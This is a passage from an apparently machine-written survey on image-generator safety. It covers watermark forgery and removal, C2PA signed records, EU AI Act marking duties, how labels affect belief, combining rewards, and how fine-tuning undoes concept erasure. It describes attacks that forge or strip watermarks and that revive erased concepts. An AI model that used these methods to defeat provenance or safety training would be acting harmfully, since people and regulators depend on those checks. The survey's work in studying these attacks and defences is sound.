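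A watermark's resistance to removal can conflict with its resistance to forgery. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) found that Stable Signature withstood forgery but not removal, while the reverse was true of Gaussian Shading.

Gesny and Giboulot argue that most modern encoder-decoder systems, which add the mark after generation, have no secret key, so someone with access to the networks can learn to write any customer's payload. Their alternative, SNW, hides the payload in a secret set of directions inside the network. It reaches a capacity of 656 bits, compared with 256 for the best earlier system of the same design. The key prevents a forger from learning the code by studying marked pictures, but it doesn't address small pixel changes designed to fool the decoder. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*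 (2026), by the same two researchers, reports that classic methods without neural networks were more secure than modern ones in realistic conditions and just as robust. The results for the older marks in *Luminark* suggest that this depends on which classic method is used.

Lai and colleagues propose CSGuard, a system that ties the noise to a secret matrix. During generation, it forces part of the latent to satisfy an equation involving the matrix, and only someone who has the matrix can invert the picture correctly. In their tests, this reduced the success rate of reprompting from 100% to 28.12%, and the detector still found every genuine mark. A forger who can try several times would still often succeed.

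Other defences tie the mark to what the picture shows, so it becomes invalid when someone moves it to different content. *SemBind* (2026) does this through the signs of the starting noise. *IRIS* (2026) derives the link from the finished picture's visual content and needs no stored record of each picture.

Tripwire-WM, from Wang and colleagues, goes further and reports the forgery. It uses the sizes of the noise values, which Gaussian Shading and the PRC watermark leave random:

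1. The program writes an ordinary watermark into the signs and generates a draft picture.
2. A secret neural network condenses the draft's content into a short code.
3. The program writes the code, encrypted and with error correction, into the sizes of the noise values.
4. It generates the final picture from the same signs and the new sizes.

To write a bit, the program either keeps a size or replaces it with the one at the mirrored position in the distribution. For example, a size of 1.28, at the 80th percentile, either stays or becomes 0.25, at the 20th percentile. The altered sizes still have exactly the ordinary distribution, so the mark remains undetectable.

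The detector reads the code and compares it with what the picture shows. A forged picture carries the code of its source picture, so a valid mark with a code that doesn't match the picture is evidence of forgery, and the code also identifies the source. If heavy editing has made the code unreadable, the detector rejects the picture as unverified rather than as a forgery.

In the researchers' tests, the forger had the model owner's generator. Tripwire-WM accepted none of the imprinted pictures and at most 1.8% of the reprompted ones, while SemBind accepted up to 55.0% of the imprinted pictures and up to 46.2% of the reprompted ones. Tripwire-WM still accepted at least 99% of genuine marked pictures at a false positive rate of one in a million. An earlier detector that looks for unusual noise flagged only 20–24% of reprompted forgeries and wrongly flagged about 97% of genuine pictures that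 had been blurred.

SynthID-Image uses similar ideas. Google trains its encoder to make each mark depend on the picture, so a copied mark is less likely to work on another picture. Gowal and colleagues also suggest storing a compact description of every generated picture in a database and accepting a mark only if the picture matches an entry. This would catch many forgeries, but storage costs and accidental matches grow with the database, so a company might have to delete old entries.

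Tripwire-WM's protection assumes that the forger can't submit pictures to the detector and that the network that condenses the content stays secret. A public detector would break the first assumption, because a forger could keep adjusting a picture until it passed.

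## Signed records, public detectors and the duty to mark

A watermark has room for little more than an identifier. Signed metadata, a cryptographically signed record attached to the image file, can also hold the name of the tool, the time and a list of edits. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies usually call these records "Content Credentials" in public.

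### What the record contains

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, calls the record a manifest. It has three parts:

- The assertions are separate statements about the file, for example that an AI model created it or that someone cropped it. One of them holds a hash of the picture, a number calculated from the data that changes if anyone alters a single pixel.
- The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each.
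- The claim signature is a number that the signer calculates from the claim with a secret key. Anyone can verify it with the matching public key.

The signer is normally the company that makes the software or camera, not the person using it. Naming a person requires an additional statement with its own signature. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* treats that signed statement as an independent reason for trust.

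Suppose someone generates a picture of a flooded railway station with ChatGPT, and someone else paints out the water. The picture no longer matches the hash in its assertion. The second person can correct that hash, but then the assertion doesn't match its hash in the claim. If they correct the claim too, the signature fails, and they can't produce a new one in OpenAI's name without OpenAI's secret key. With SHA-256, one of the hash functions listed in imgkey's explainer on the format, the chance that an altered file gives the old hash by luck is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, so it's much easier to delete the record than to make the altered picture pass.

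### How a viewer checks it

C2PA sets out the validation in order:

1. The program finds the newest manifest in the file, and the claim inside it.
2. It verifies the signature and the time-stamp, and checks whether anyone has revoked the signer's certificate.
3. It recalculates the hash of each assertion.
4. It repeats the process for any earlier pictures that went into this one.
5. It compares the picture itself with the recorded hash.

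A valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key signed the claim. To link the key to a company, the program follows a chain of certificates from the signer up to an authority it already trusts. C2PA maintains a list of such authorities, according to imgkey. Because certificates expire, the time-stamp lets a viewer confirm years later that the certificate was valid on the day of signing.

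OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, shows a sample result with a trusted record, the issuer "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", the model and a generation time accurate to the second. OpenAI advises users not to rely on a record that fails validation.

The signature doesn't guarantee that the statements are true, because a dishonest signer can sign a false one. Somebody could also display a generated picture on a good screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its photographs. The record would then correctly show that a camera captured the picture, but not that the picture was originally generated.

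### Durability, detail and trust

The record is stored beside the pixels, so it is easily lost. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it can disappear through uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing or screenshots. When a platform strips the record, the viewer loses the issuer, tool, time and edit history, and the file looks like one that never had a record. The standard allows a watermark to carry an identifier for looking up a lost record, but this only works if someone kept a copy.

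| | C2PA record | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Location | In the file, beside the pixels | In the pixels |
| After a screenshot | Gone | Usually still detectable |
| Detail | Issuer, tool, time, edits | Mainly which company's tools made or edited the picture |
| Who can check it | Anyone with software for the standard | Google, and partners with a detector |
| What the viewer has to trust | The signer and the authorities that certify it | The company that runs the detector, and its error rate |

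A sceptical viewer can repeat the C2PA calculation on their own computer, but with SynthID they have to accept the answer that Google or OpenAI returns.

### One picture from ChatGPT to a public checker

OpenAI attaches both a record and a watermark to supported images, so the image of the flooded station starts with both. A friend posts a screenshot of it, the platform compresses it, and someone else crops and reposts it. The table shows what OpenAI's checker would probably report at each stage. The last row covers a real photograph of a flood, taken with a phone that doesn't sign its pictures.

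| File | C2PA record | SynthID | What a viewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original download | Trusted, issued by OpenAI | Detected | OpenAI's tools generated or exported it, at the stated time |
| Screenshot | Absent | Probably detected | It came from OpenAI's tools, perhaps with no model or time given |
| Cropped, compressed repost | Absent | Probably detected | The same |
| Heavily altered copy | Absent | Perhaps not detected | Nothing definite |
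| Real photograph | Absent | Not detected | Nothing definite |

A negative result doesn't show that a photograph is real, because a heavily altered copy of a generated image can also come back negative. OpenAI lists several other reasons for a missing signal, including an older model, an unsupported product and an unsupported file type. Its checker also looks only for OpenAI's own signals, so a picture from Google's generator would come back negative.

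Finding a mark on a picture tells a checker much more than finding none. As a rough example, suppose a journalist thinks a picture is as likely to be generated as real. Suppose also that 60% of generated pictures carry a mark that the checker recognises, that 95% of those marks survive, and that the checker flags one real photograph in 1,000. A positive result raises the probability that the picture is generated from 50% to 99.8%, while a negative one lowers it only to 30%. People who want to deceive will choose generators that don't add a mark. If only 10% of their pictures carry one, a negative result lowers the probability from 50% to 48%.

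A positive result is weaker evidence when generated pictures are rare. Under the first set of assumptions, if 1% of uploaded files are generated, 15% of the flagged files are real photographs.

Even a correct positive result shows only that a company's tools were used. OpenAI says that its checker doesn't show who made an image or why, or whether it is accurate, unedited or in its proper context. Google's detector reports that a file was "made or edited" with AI. Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* points out that a touched-up photograph and a wholly invented scene might therefore get the same label.

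Google opened that detector to everyone on 7 October 2026. Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that the detector had flagged five images shared by politicians, although the people who posted them said they hadn't used AI. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Five cases aren't enough to estimate the overall error rate, and the denials don't prove that the detector was wrong. Someone can also use an AI feature on a phone without thinking of the result as an AI picture. In a test by the technology site CNET, reported in VietNamNet's *'Ảnh này có phải AI không?', Google giúp bạn trả lời*, the detector found SynthID in an iPhone photograph that had been edited with Apple's Reframe tool. Still, a politician wrongly accused of faking a photograph has good reason to complain, and Google itself advises people to collect other evidence before deciding.

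### Who has adopted the marks

OpenAI has attached C2PA records to its images since 2024. On 19 May 2026, it added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface, and released a preview of its public checker. It extended the watermark to audio in July, and announced in October that it was extending the work to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act.

Google announced on the same day in May that the Korean company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs were also adopting SynthID. In *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, Richardson and Kohli (2026) add that NVIDIA marks video from its Cosmos models. By July, Google counted Apple among its partners too. A partnership doesn't guarantee that all of the partner's products are covered. In CNET's test, the detector recognised pictures made directly in ChatGPT but not those from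 Apple's Playground app, which uses a ChatGPT model.

Companies have also begun to mark real photographs, which could eventually make a missing record more informative. Google's Pixel 10 phone signs pictures in its camera app, and Richardson and Kohli report that Meta will label such pictures on Instagram. But Apple doesn't take part in C2PA and uses its own method for original photographs, according to VietNamNet.

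On 14 August, Google began letting Gemini users turn off the visible watermark on images, videos and songs, except in countries where the law requires it (Thurrott, 2026). According to Gemini's announcement, quoted by Android Authority, SynthID and the C2PA record will always remain. These help people who check the file, but without the visible mark, someone scrolling past the picture on their phone gets no warning.

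Kohli (2026) announced Google's public detector in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. By then the company had marked more than 180 billion images and videos, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Opens SynthID Detector To All*, up from 100 billion in May. That is an increase of about 570 million files a day. Google also reported more than 1 million verification requests a day across Search, Gemini and Chrome, not counting the new site. Even if each request concerned a different marked file, people would be checking only about one file for every 570 newly marked. Platforms could check far more pictures automatically, and Google began offering businesses an interface for this in May.

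### Article 50 of the AI Act

Marking is now a legal duty in the EU. Article 50 of the AI Act divides this duty between the provider, which develops a generator and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the generator professionally.

Providers must mark output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The European Commission adds that the technical solutions must be as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the type of content. The duty doesn't cover tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied, nor does it cover systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

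Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which the law defines as images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely seem authentic. *Label Me This* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, explains that under the Commission's guidelines, intent to deceive is irrelevant. Deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works must still be disclosed, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The exemption for purely personal use also applies here, so many people who make deepfakes don't have to disclose them.

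A newspaper that publishes a deepfake can't rely on the generator's hidden mark, because readers can't see it. Nor does a visible caption satisfy the provider's duty. Because these duties are separate, Google could offer to hide visible marks less than two weeks after the law took effect.

Both duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking, but deployers got no delay, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). The provider of a generator launched on 3 August had to mark images from the start. The delay came from the same package of amendments that banned intimate deepfakes.

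Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. As with the ban on intimate deepfakes, the lower of the two amounts applies to small and medium-sized enterprises and the higher to larger companies. A company with a turnover of €2 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €60 million.

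The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, is meant to help companies comply. It is voluntary and adds no duties. The section for providers covers marking and detection, and uses the law's four criteria as its technical standard. The section for deployers covers the design and placement of labels, and an annex offers an optional EU icon in three variants. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that their methods are good enough.

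Neither of the two main techniques alone meets all four criteria well. A C2PA record is interoperable, because any software that follows the standard can read it, but it isn't robust. SynthID is robust, but a viewer needs Google's or a partner's detector to check for it. Using both, as Google and OpenAI do, is sensible, although it adds another system that can fail or raise a false alarm.

### Whether labels change what people believe

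A label states how a picture was made, but viewers may draw other conclusions from it. Two sets of experiments on news headlines suggest which conclusions they might draw, although people may respond differently to pictures.

Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label lowered both belief in a headline and willingness to share it, regardless of whether it was true or whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants tended to assume that an AI had written the labelled headlines with no human supervision. If pictures work the same way, a charity that labels an accurate AI-generated illustration will lose some credibility.

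Labelling some items can also raise trust in the unlabelled ones. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, put warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. People who saw this mix rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, presumably because a missing warning no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check.

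This matters for Article 50 because, as Jones Walker points out, the people most responsible for impersonation and fraud are the least likely to apply a label. Their unlabelled forgeries could become more credible as honest publishers label more of their pictures. Records attached to real photographs might counteract this, as the "verified" marks did, but only if viewers see them often enough to notice when one is missing.

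Google signed the Code on 24 July but objected that overlapping labels and legal disclosures could confuse people. Massin (2026) offers no data for this in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, and Google has an interest in lighter rules. However, the experiments somewhat support the narrower worry that people read more into a label than it states.

### Objections from open-weight developers

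People who run a downloaded model can leave out most watermarks, so a duty to mark may burden honest developers without stopping dishonest users. The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its duties, but not from Article 50. A small team may also be unable to run a public detector.

One reply is that the law requires marks to be robust only as far as is feasible, taking cost into account. A mark built into the model's weights, like Stable Signature's, would remain in most casual users' pictures. A company that builds an app on a downloaded model and sells the app under its own name is also a provider, so it has to mark the app's output even if the model's original developer didn't.

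These replies don't deal with someone who runs a model at home to deceive. Closed systems have a similar problem, since the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, notes that internet users have built tools said to remove SynthID. The case for the duty rests on the large number of ordinary pictures made with ordinary products, and it would be stronger if regulators didn't present marking as protection against determined forgers.

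### Objections from privacy advocates

A record of when, where and with what device someone took a picture can endanger a person who films police violence. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people document human-rights abuses, warned in its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* that systems for making these records could aid surveillance. It also worried about people who can't or dare not use them. If editors and courts come to expect a signed record, they may dismiss genuine footage that lacks one.

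C2PA doesn't require a person's name, since the identity statement is separate, but a device and a time may still be enough to identify someone. The second worry is harder to answer because it grows as the system succeeds. Platforms can reduce it by showing a record when there is one and drawing no conclusion when there isn't.

Public checkers raise a smaller concern, because people have to upload pictures that may be private. Google requires users to sign in and, according to VietNamNet, promises to delete each file once the result appears. OpenAI tells developers not to infer an account or an individual from a result, and limits the number of requests to prevent misuse.

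A watermark's payload could still identify a customer, and ordinary users have no way to read it, so their anonymity depends on the company's policy. They can read a C2PA record and strip it before publishing. Being able to remove the record so easily protects a photographer at a protest, but it also frustrates fact-checkers.

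## How the aims support and undercut one another

A company that offers an image generator has to pursue many of these aims in one product, and often in the same model weights. Sometimes two aims require different pictures. In other cases, one picture could satisfy both aims, but training the model for one undoes its training for the other.

### What it takes to judge each aim

| Aim | What a judge has to see |
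|---|---|
| Human preference | The picture and its prompt, usually beside a rival picture |
| Prompt fidelity | The picture and its prompt |
| Factual correctness | The picture, its prompt and reliable facts about the world |
| Personalisation | The picture, its prompt and the reference photographs |
| Harm avoidance | The picture and its prompt, and sometimes the age or consent of the person shown |
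| Watermarking | The picture and a secret key or trained detector |
| Variety and demographic balance | A whole set of pictures for the same prompt |

A reward model usually calculates a score r(x, c) from one picture x and one prompt c. Suppose a swimmer requests a picture of herself in a bikini, and a stalker uses the same prompt to request an identical picture of her. The model has to give both pictures the same score, because the requests differ only in her consent, which is not one of the model's inputs. Developers could solve this by giving the model more information, such as a record of consent, the reference photographs or the watermark key.

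More information about each picture doesn't help with variety. If a generator draws male doctors with probability p, its average reward is

p·r_m + (1 − p)·r_w

where r_m and r_w are the rewards for a male and a female doctor. This is a straight line in p. If the rewards differ, the best generator draws only men or only women, and if they are equal, every value of p is equally good. No choice of rewards makes an even split the single best answer.

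A penalty for departing from the reference model changes this, but not in a useful way. If the reference model draws men 90% of the time and the rewards are equal, the trained model also draws men 90% of the time. To reach an even split, the reward for drawing a woman must be higher by β·log 9, or about 2.2β, where β is the strength of the penalty. On a prompt where the reference model already draws equal numbers, the same gap would produce 90% women. Scoring a whole set of pictures can reward an even split directly, for instance by subtracting a penalty when the share of women strays from half.

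### Whether watermarking is alignment

Watermarking fits awkwardly among the other aims because marking an abusive forgery meets its objective as well as marking an accurate diagram does. The only requirement concerning the picture is that the mark should hardly change it. A service can also add the mark after generation, without changing the generator. Watermarking doesn't count as alignment if alignment means training a model on human preferences.

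Watermarking arguably belongs among these aims because human intent covers more people than the user. Someone who sees a picture of a flooded station wants to know whether the flood happened, and EU law now gives that wish some force. A generator can follow every prompt perfectly and still produce images that deceive this viewer. Watermarking seems to align a service with later viewers and regulators, without changing what the model draws.

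Watermarking conflicts with the other aims mostly for technical reasons. Few people have to choose between a picture they like and a marked one, except users who want to pass a generated picture off as a photograph. The harder problem is keeping the mark readable when someone changes the generator's weights for another purpose.

### Weighted sums and constraints

Even with a good score for every aim, a developer has to decide how the scores combine. Suppose a system has drawn two pictures for a prompt. Picture A has a preference score of 9 out of 10 and a 0.30 probability of being harmful, while picture B has a preference score of 6 and a probability of 0.01. A weighted sum gives each picture the score

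S = preference − w·(probability of harm)

With a weight w of 5, A scores 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 and B scores 6 − 0.05 = 5.95, so the system shows A. A system with a constraint instead discards every picture above a limit, say 0.05, and shows the most preferred of the rest, which is B.

Any weight above 3/0.29 = 10.3 also ranks B above A under the sum, but only for this pair. At a weight of 11, a picture with a preference score of 10 and the same 0.30 risk as A would score 6.7, against 5.89 for B.

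A weight on risk high enough to reproduce the limit in every case also makes the system give up score for small reductions in risk. The weight has to exceed 10,000 for the system to rank a picture with a score of 0 and a risk of 0.050 above one with a score of 10 and a risk of 0.051. With that weight, the system would also rank a score of 3 with a risk of 0.001 above a score of 9 with a risk of 0.002, although both risks are far below the limit.

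Harm to third parties is better treated as a constraint than as a term in a weighted sum, because a weighted sum lets the user's enjoyment offset damage to someone else. Lei and colleagues propose such a constraint, a "universal safety floor" beneath each user's own safety settings. Weighted sums make more sense when the same person experiences both the gain and the loss, as when a user accepts a slightly less faithful picture because it looks better.

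A constraint on risk still depends on how well risk is estimated. Under a limit of 0.05, a picture scored 0.049 passes and one scored 0.051 fails, although no classifier can reliably distinguish the two. If every picture exceeds the limit, the system has to try again or refuse, so a strict limit can increase over-refusal.

Limiting the average risk during training is much easier than limiting the risk of each picture. A standard method uses a weighted sum, raising the weight on risk when the average risk is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. If A and B were the only possible pictures, the best generator under an average limit of 0.05 would draw A 13.8% of the time, because 0.138 × 0.30 + 0.862 × 0.01 = 0.05. About one picture in seven would still have a risk of 0.30, so the service would also need to check each finished picture.

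### Training with several rewards

When a model is trained on a single reward, traits that the reward doesn't measure can drift. McAllister and colleagues list three partial remedies: using several rewards, limiting how far the model moves from its starting point, and mixing in some of the original training. They think the real goal, such as a more beautiful picture with expressive lighting, can't be written as a loss function, so using several rewards only approximates it more closely.

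The result depends on how the developer puts the rewards on a common scale. Suppose a generator draws four pictures for a prompt, and training uses a preference score and a check that gives 1 if the picture matches the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The table compares two ways of calculating each picture's advantage. The first adds the rewards and normalises the total within the group, while the second normalises each reward separately before adding them.

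| Picture | Preference | Prompt match | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.98 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0 | −1.02 | −1.45 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0 | −0.98 | 0.34 |

Equal weights don't guarantee that the rewards have equal influence. If the program adds the rewards before normalising them, preference hardly counts, because its scores vary so little. If it normalises them first, a preference gap of 0.03 makes training discourage picture 1, which matches the prompt, and encourage picture 4, which doesn't.

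Few controlled experiments have measured the effects of training with several rewards. Hong and colleagues added a reward for avoiding visible defects, which made pictures more realistic but lowered their aesthetic score. Alibaba's Qwen team trained with three rewards but made too many other choices at the same time to show how much the combination contributed.

The experiments with DivRL, a method for varying a personalised subject's pose, come closest to directly comparing two ways of combining aims: adding their scores together, or setting a threshold for one of them. Only the version with a threshold improved both resemblance and variety, and the improvements were small.

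### Personalisation and safety training

Personalisation and concept erasure often change the same weights, so teaching a model a new subject can undo its safety training. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) found that ordinary fine-tuning can bring back suppressed concepts even when the user has no harmful purpose. It also reports that this can happen after very few training steps or with very few pictures, and that the effect is stronger when the new pictures resemble the suppressed concept.

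A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can filter the pictures its customers upload, but the paper found that such controls don't fully prevent the loss of safety training, and the customer may not know it has happened. The paper proposes Modular LoRA, which keeps the safety training and the customer's fine-tuning in separate sets of added weights and merges them when generating images.

In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly an erased style returns. They took a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from which ESD had erased Van Gogh's style and fine-tuned it on pictures in that style. By step 100, the model could again draw in the style, including subjects absent from the new pictures, such as a cat. They conclude that fine-tuning the erased model was essentially the same as fine-tuning the original. This fits the evidence that the weights keep the ability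 to draw a concept after some kinds of erasure.

Immunisation tries to make a model hard to fine-tune towards a chosen concept. An earlier method, IMMA, was so aggressive that fine-tuning on the concept produced only noise, but it also damaged harmless concepts. GIFT tries to limit that damage by alternating between two kinds of training step:

1. On safe pictures, the program reduces the ordinary denoising loss, which preserves the model's general skills.
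2. On pictures of the harmful concept, it changes only the cross-attention layers, to make the model worse at denoising these pictures and to scramble the network's internal response to them.

The loss for the harmful pictures is

L = −E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² ] + β·Σ‖h_j − n_j‖²

Here h_j is the output of the network's layer j, n_j is random noise with the same mean and variance, and β sets the weight of the scrambling. A model can become bad at drawing a concept while its inner layers still carry information about it. The scrambling is meant to remove that information, which later fine-tuning could otherwise use.

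Alternating between the two losses differs slightly from adding them, because each step on harmful pictures starts from weights that a safe step has just changed. This adds a correction to the combined update. Abdalla and colleagues credit the correction with preventing the two aims from working against each other. But it is proportional to the product of two learning rates, so its effect at any single step is probably small.

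Tests of GIFT covered 26 objects, 10 artistic styles and explicit content. Each style had 20 pictures for immunising the model and 20 others for fine-tuning it afterwards. GIFT kept the model from learning Van Gogh's style until about step 600 of fine-tuning. After that, the model began to copy the training pictures but still couldn't apply the style to a cat. On objects, GIFT generally resisted fine-tuning somewhat less than IMMA, but it preserved harmless concepts much better.

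That improves on ESD, but a delay of a few hundred steps is modest when an ordinary DreamBooth run takes about 1,000. Stronger resistance could also make the model less useful for personalisation. Abdalla and colleagues see GIFT's limited ability to learn from new pictures as an advantage when those pictures are harmless.

### Fine-tuning and watermarks

Watermarks in a model's weights have the same problem. In *SleeperMark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) put three such marks into Stable Diffusion 1.4, then used LoRA to teach the marked models the style of the Naruto cartoons.

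| Mark | What the marked model does | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| AquaLoRA | Hides a message in its pictures | Message unreadable after fewer than 100 steps |
| WatermarkDM | Draws a stored picture in response to a secret prompt | Picture unrecognisable after about 800 steps |
| SleeperMark | Hides a message when the prompt begins with a secret trigger | Nearly all bits correct after 1,600 steps |

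SleeperMark trains the model on ordinary prompts and on the same prompts with the trigger added, so that it hides the message only when the trigger is present and otherwise draws what the original model would have drawn. The supplement to *SleeperMark* (2025) explains why this watermark might last longer than WatermarkDM's. WatermarkDM memorises its picture much as DreamBooth memorises a dog, so learning new subjects interferes with it. A trigger that works with any subject may be less exposed to such interference, although the paper presents this as a hypothesis.

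SleeperMark marks only pictures made from prompts that contain the trigger. The model's owner can send such prompts to a suspicious service to check whether it runs a copy of the model. The mark doesn't help most viewers, because someone who finds one of that service's ordinary pictures on social media can't use it to learn that a machine made the picture. SleeperMark therefore protects the developer's property but wouldn't satisfy a legal duty to mark all output. *RoMa* (Xie, Min and colleagues, 2025) also addresses the vulnerability of ownership marks to fine-tuning.

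For pictures meant for the public, the stage at which the watermark is added matters more. Personalisation with LoRA usually leaves the latent-to-pixel decoder unchanged, so a watermark built into that decoder, such as Stable Signature's, should in principle survive. A service that watermarks finished pictures can mark those from a personalised model like any others.

Personalising a model by fine-tuning can also spread a watermark, whereas with AquaLoRA it erased one. *FT-Shield* (2023) adds a watermark to an owner's pictures so that a model fine-tuned on them reproduces it in new pictures. The watermark is trained using the generator's fine-tuning loss, which helps the generator learn it quickly.

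### Robust marks and forgery

Making a watermark survive more edits can make it easier to forge. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (*Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, 2026) tested StegaStamp and HiDDeN, two systems that hide a 100-bit message in a finished picture. They trained each system with and without simulated edits such as noise and compression. The table shows the percentage of a user's secret bits that the detector read correctly from forged pictures. Guessing would give 50%.

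| System and pictures | Trained without edits | Trained with edits | With edits and a protective loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp, everyday scenes | 65.4 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| StegaStamp, faces | 84.8 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| HiDDeN, everyday scenes | 54.5 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| HiDDeN, faces | 57.5 | 58.8 | 58.4 |

Robustness training raised the average figure from 65.55% to 78.43%, but almost all of the increase came from StegaStamp. If the bits read from unmarked pictures behave like coin flips, a detector that allows one false alarm in a million must require at least 74 of 100 bits to match. For everyday scenes, StegaStamp's average forgery rose from well below that threshold to well above it.

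Zhang and colleagues explain that robustness training makes the encoder put more of the message into the faint difference between the marked and unmarked pictures, and makes the detector better at reading imperfect copies of that difference. Their protective loss penalises the encoder when the detector can read the message from the difference alone. With this loss, about 95% of StegaStamp's bits were still readable in forgeries, so it is far from a full solution.

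The protective loss worked better against attempts to recover the secret message itself. Robustness training had raised the share of bits an attacker could recover from 72.25% to 82.5%, and the loss brought it back down to 72.5%. The tests used small images (128 by 128 pixels) and two fairly old systems, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a current product.

Zhang and colleagues call the problem "identity leakage", where "identity" means the user's secret message. For facial identity, *A Valid Watermark Is Not a Valid Identity* (2026) found that a watermark can stay valid in an altered portrait that a face-recognition system rejects.

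### Conflicts between kinds of harm

Protection against one kind of harm can weaken protection against another. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which steers each denoising step away from a list of unsafe concepts. The usual list covers hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They varied the list and measured what percentage of the pictures produced by Stable Diffusion 1.5 were harmful.

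| Steering away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

Steering away from hate slightly increased harmful output on sexual prompts, the only case in which steering made things worse, but it cut harmful output on violent prompts by about a third. A greater practical problem is that listing more categories dilutes the steering. A developer who lists all seven categories to be safe gets a harmful picture from 48.8% of sexual prompts, compared with 3.2% for one who lists only sexual content.

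Xiang and colleagues attribute this to directions that partly cancel. If sexual content lies in the direction (1, 0) and hate in the direction (−0.6, 0.8), their average is (0.2, 0.4), so steering away from the average keeps only a fifth of the push against sexual content. Cancellation can't be the full explanation, because listing hate and sexual content together gave 5.8%, almost as good as listing sexual content alone. SLD puts all the categories into one text, and the network's prediction for a list of words needn't equal the average of its predictions for each word.

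Their remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), chooses one category at each denoising step:

1. The network predicts a direction g_i for each harmful category and a direction g_p for the user's prompt.
2. The program measures how closely each category's direction matches the prompt's, using the cosine g_i·g_p/(‖g_i‖‖g_p‖).
3. It steers away from only the closest match.

In the example above, a prompt with direction (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.8 for sexual content and 0 for hate, so the program steers away from sexual content at full strength.

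The next table gives the percentage of harmful pictures on four sets of test prompts.

| Method | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 42.2 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 28.2 |
| SLD | 12.7 | 25.2 | 15.7 | 7.1 |
| SLD with CASG | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 3.9 |
| SAFREE | 20.0 | 41.5 | 24.2 | 14.2 |
| SAFREE with CASG | 18.9 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 11.8 |

CASG helped both methods on every set, though SAFREE, which edits the encoded prompt, gained less on three of the four. Xiang and colleagues also had GPT-4o pick a harm category from the prompt before generation. This gave 20.1% on Unsafe Diffusion, worse than ordinary SLD, perhaps because some prompts mix several harms and the category stays fixed while the image is generated.

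On harmless captions, CASG hardly changed SLD's FID or CLIP score. Those two measures can miss the kind of damage that Yousaf and colleagues found with detailed questions, so they are weak evidence that CASG does no such damage. CASG also adds computation, raising SLD's predictions per step from three to nine when there are seven categories. If a picture is both violent and sexual, CASG protects against only one of those harms at any given step.

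### Combining a watermark with access control

Developers can avoid some conflicts by training two functions together. In their November 2026 system, Shi and colleagues use the special words that set the watermark to control the quality of the picture as well:

1. The service checks whether the customer has a subscription.
2. For a subscriber, it puts a trigger word and twelve code words before the prompt. Each code word stands for four bits of the customer's identifier.
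3. For a trial user it adds only the trigger word, and for an unregistered user it adds nothing.
4. The model returns a sharp, marked picture to the subscriber, a blurred preview to the trial user and a black picture to the unregistered user.

Several existing watermarks and access controls change the same component, the latent-to-pixel decoder, so combining them could damage one or the other. Shi and colleagues put the watermark in the denoising network and the access control in the decoder. They trained the decoder to give subscribers a sharp picture that already contained the watermark, so removing the watermark would have increased the loss.

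The denoising network must not treat the watermark as noise. Shi and colleagues trained it to predict, from a marked latent, the same noise that the original model predicts from the unmarked one. If the clean latent is scaled by α = 0.8 and the noise by σ = 0.6, a mark that adds 0.1 to a coordinate adds 0.08 to the noisy mixture. When the two noise predictions agree, the inferred clean values differ by 0.08/0.8 = 0.1, so the mark survives. If the new network's prediction is higher by 0.133, the difference becomes (0.08 − 0.6 × 0.133)/0.8, or about zero, and the mark disappears.

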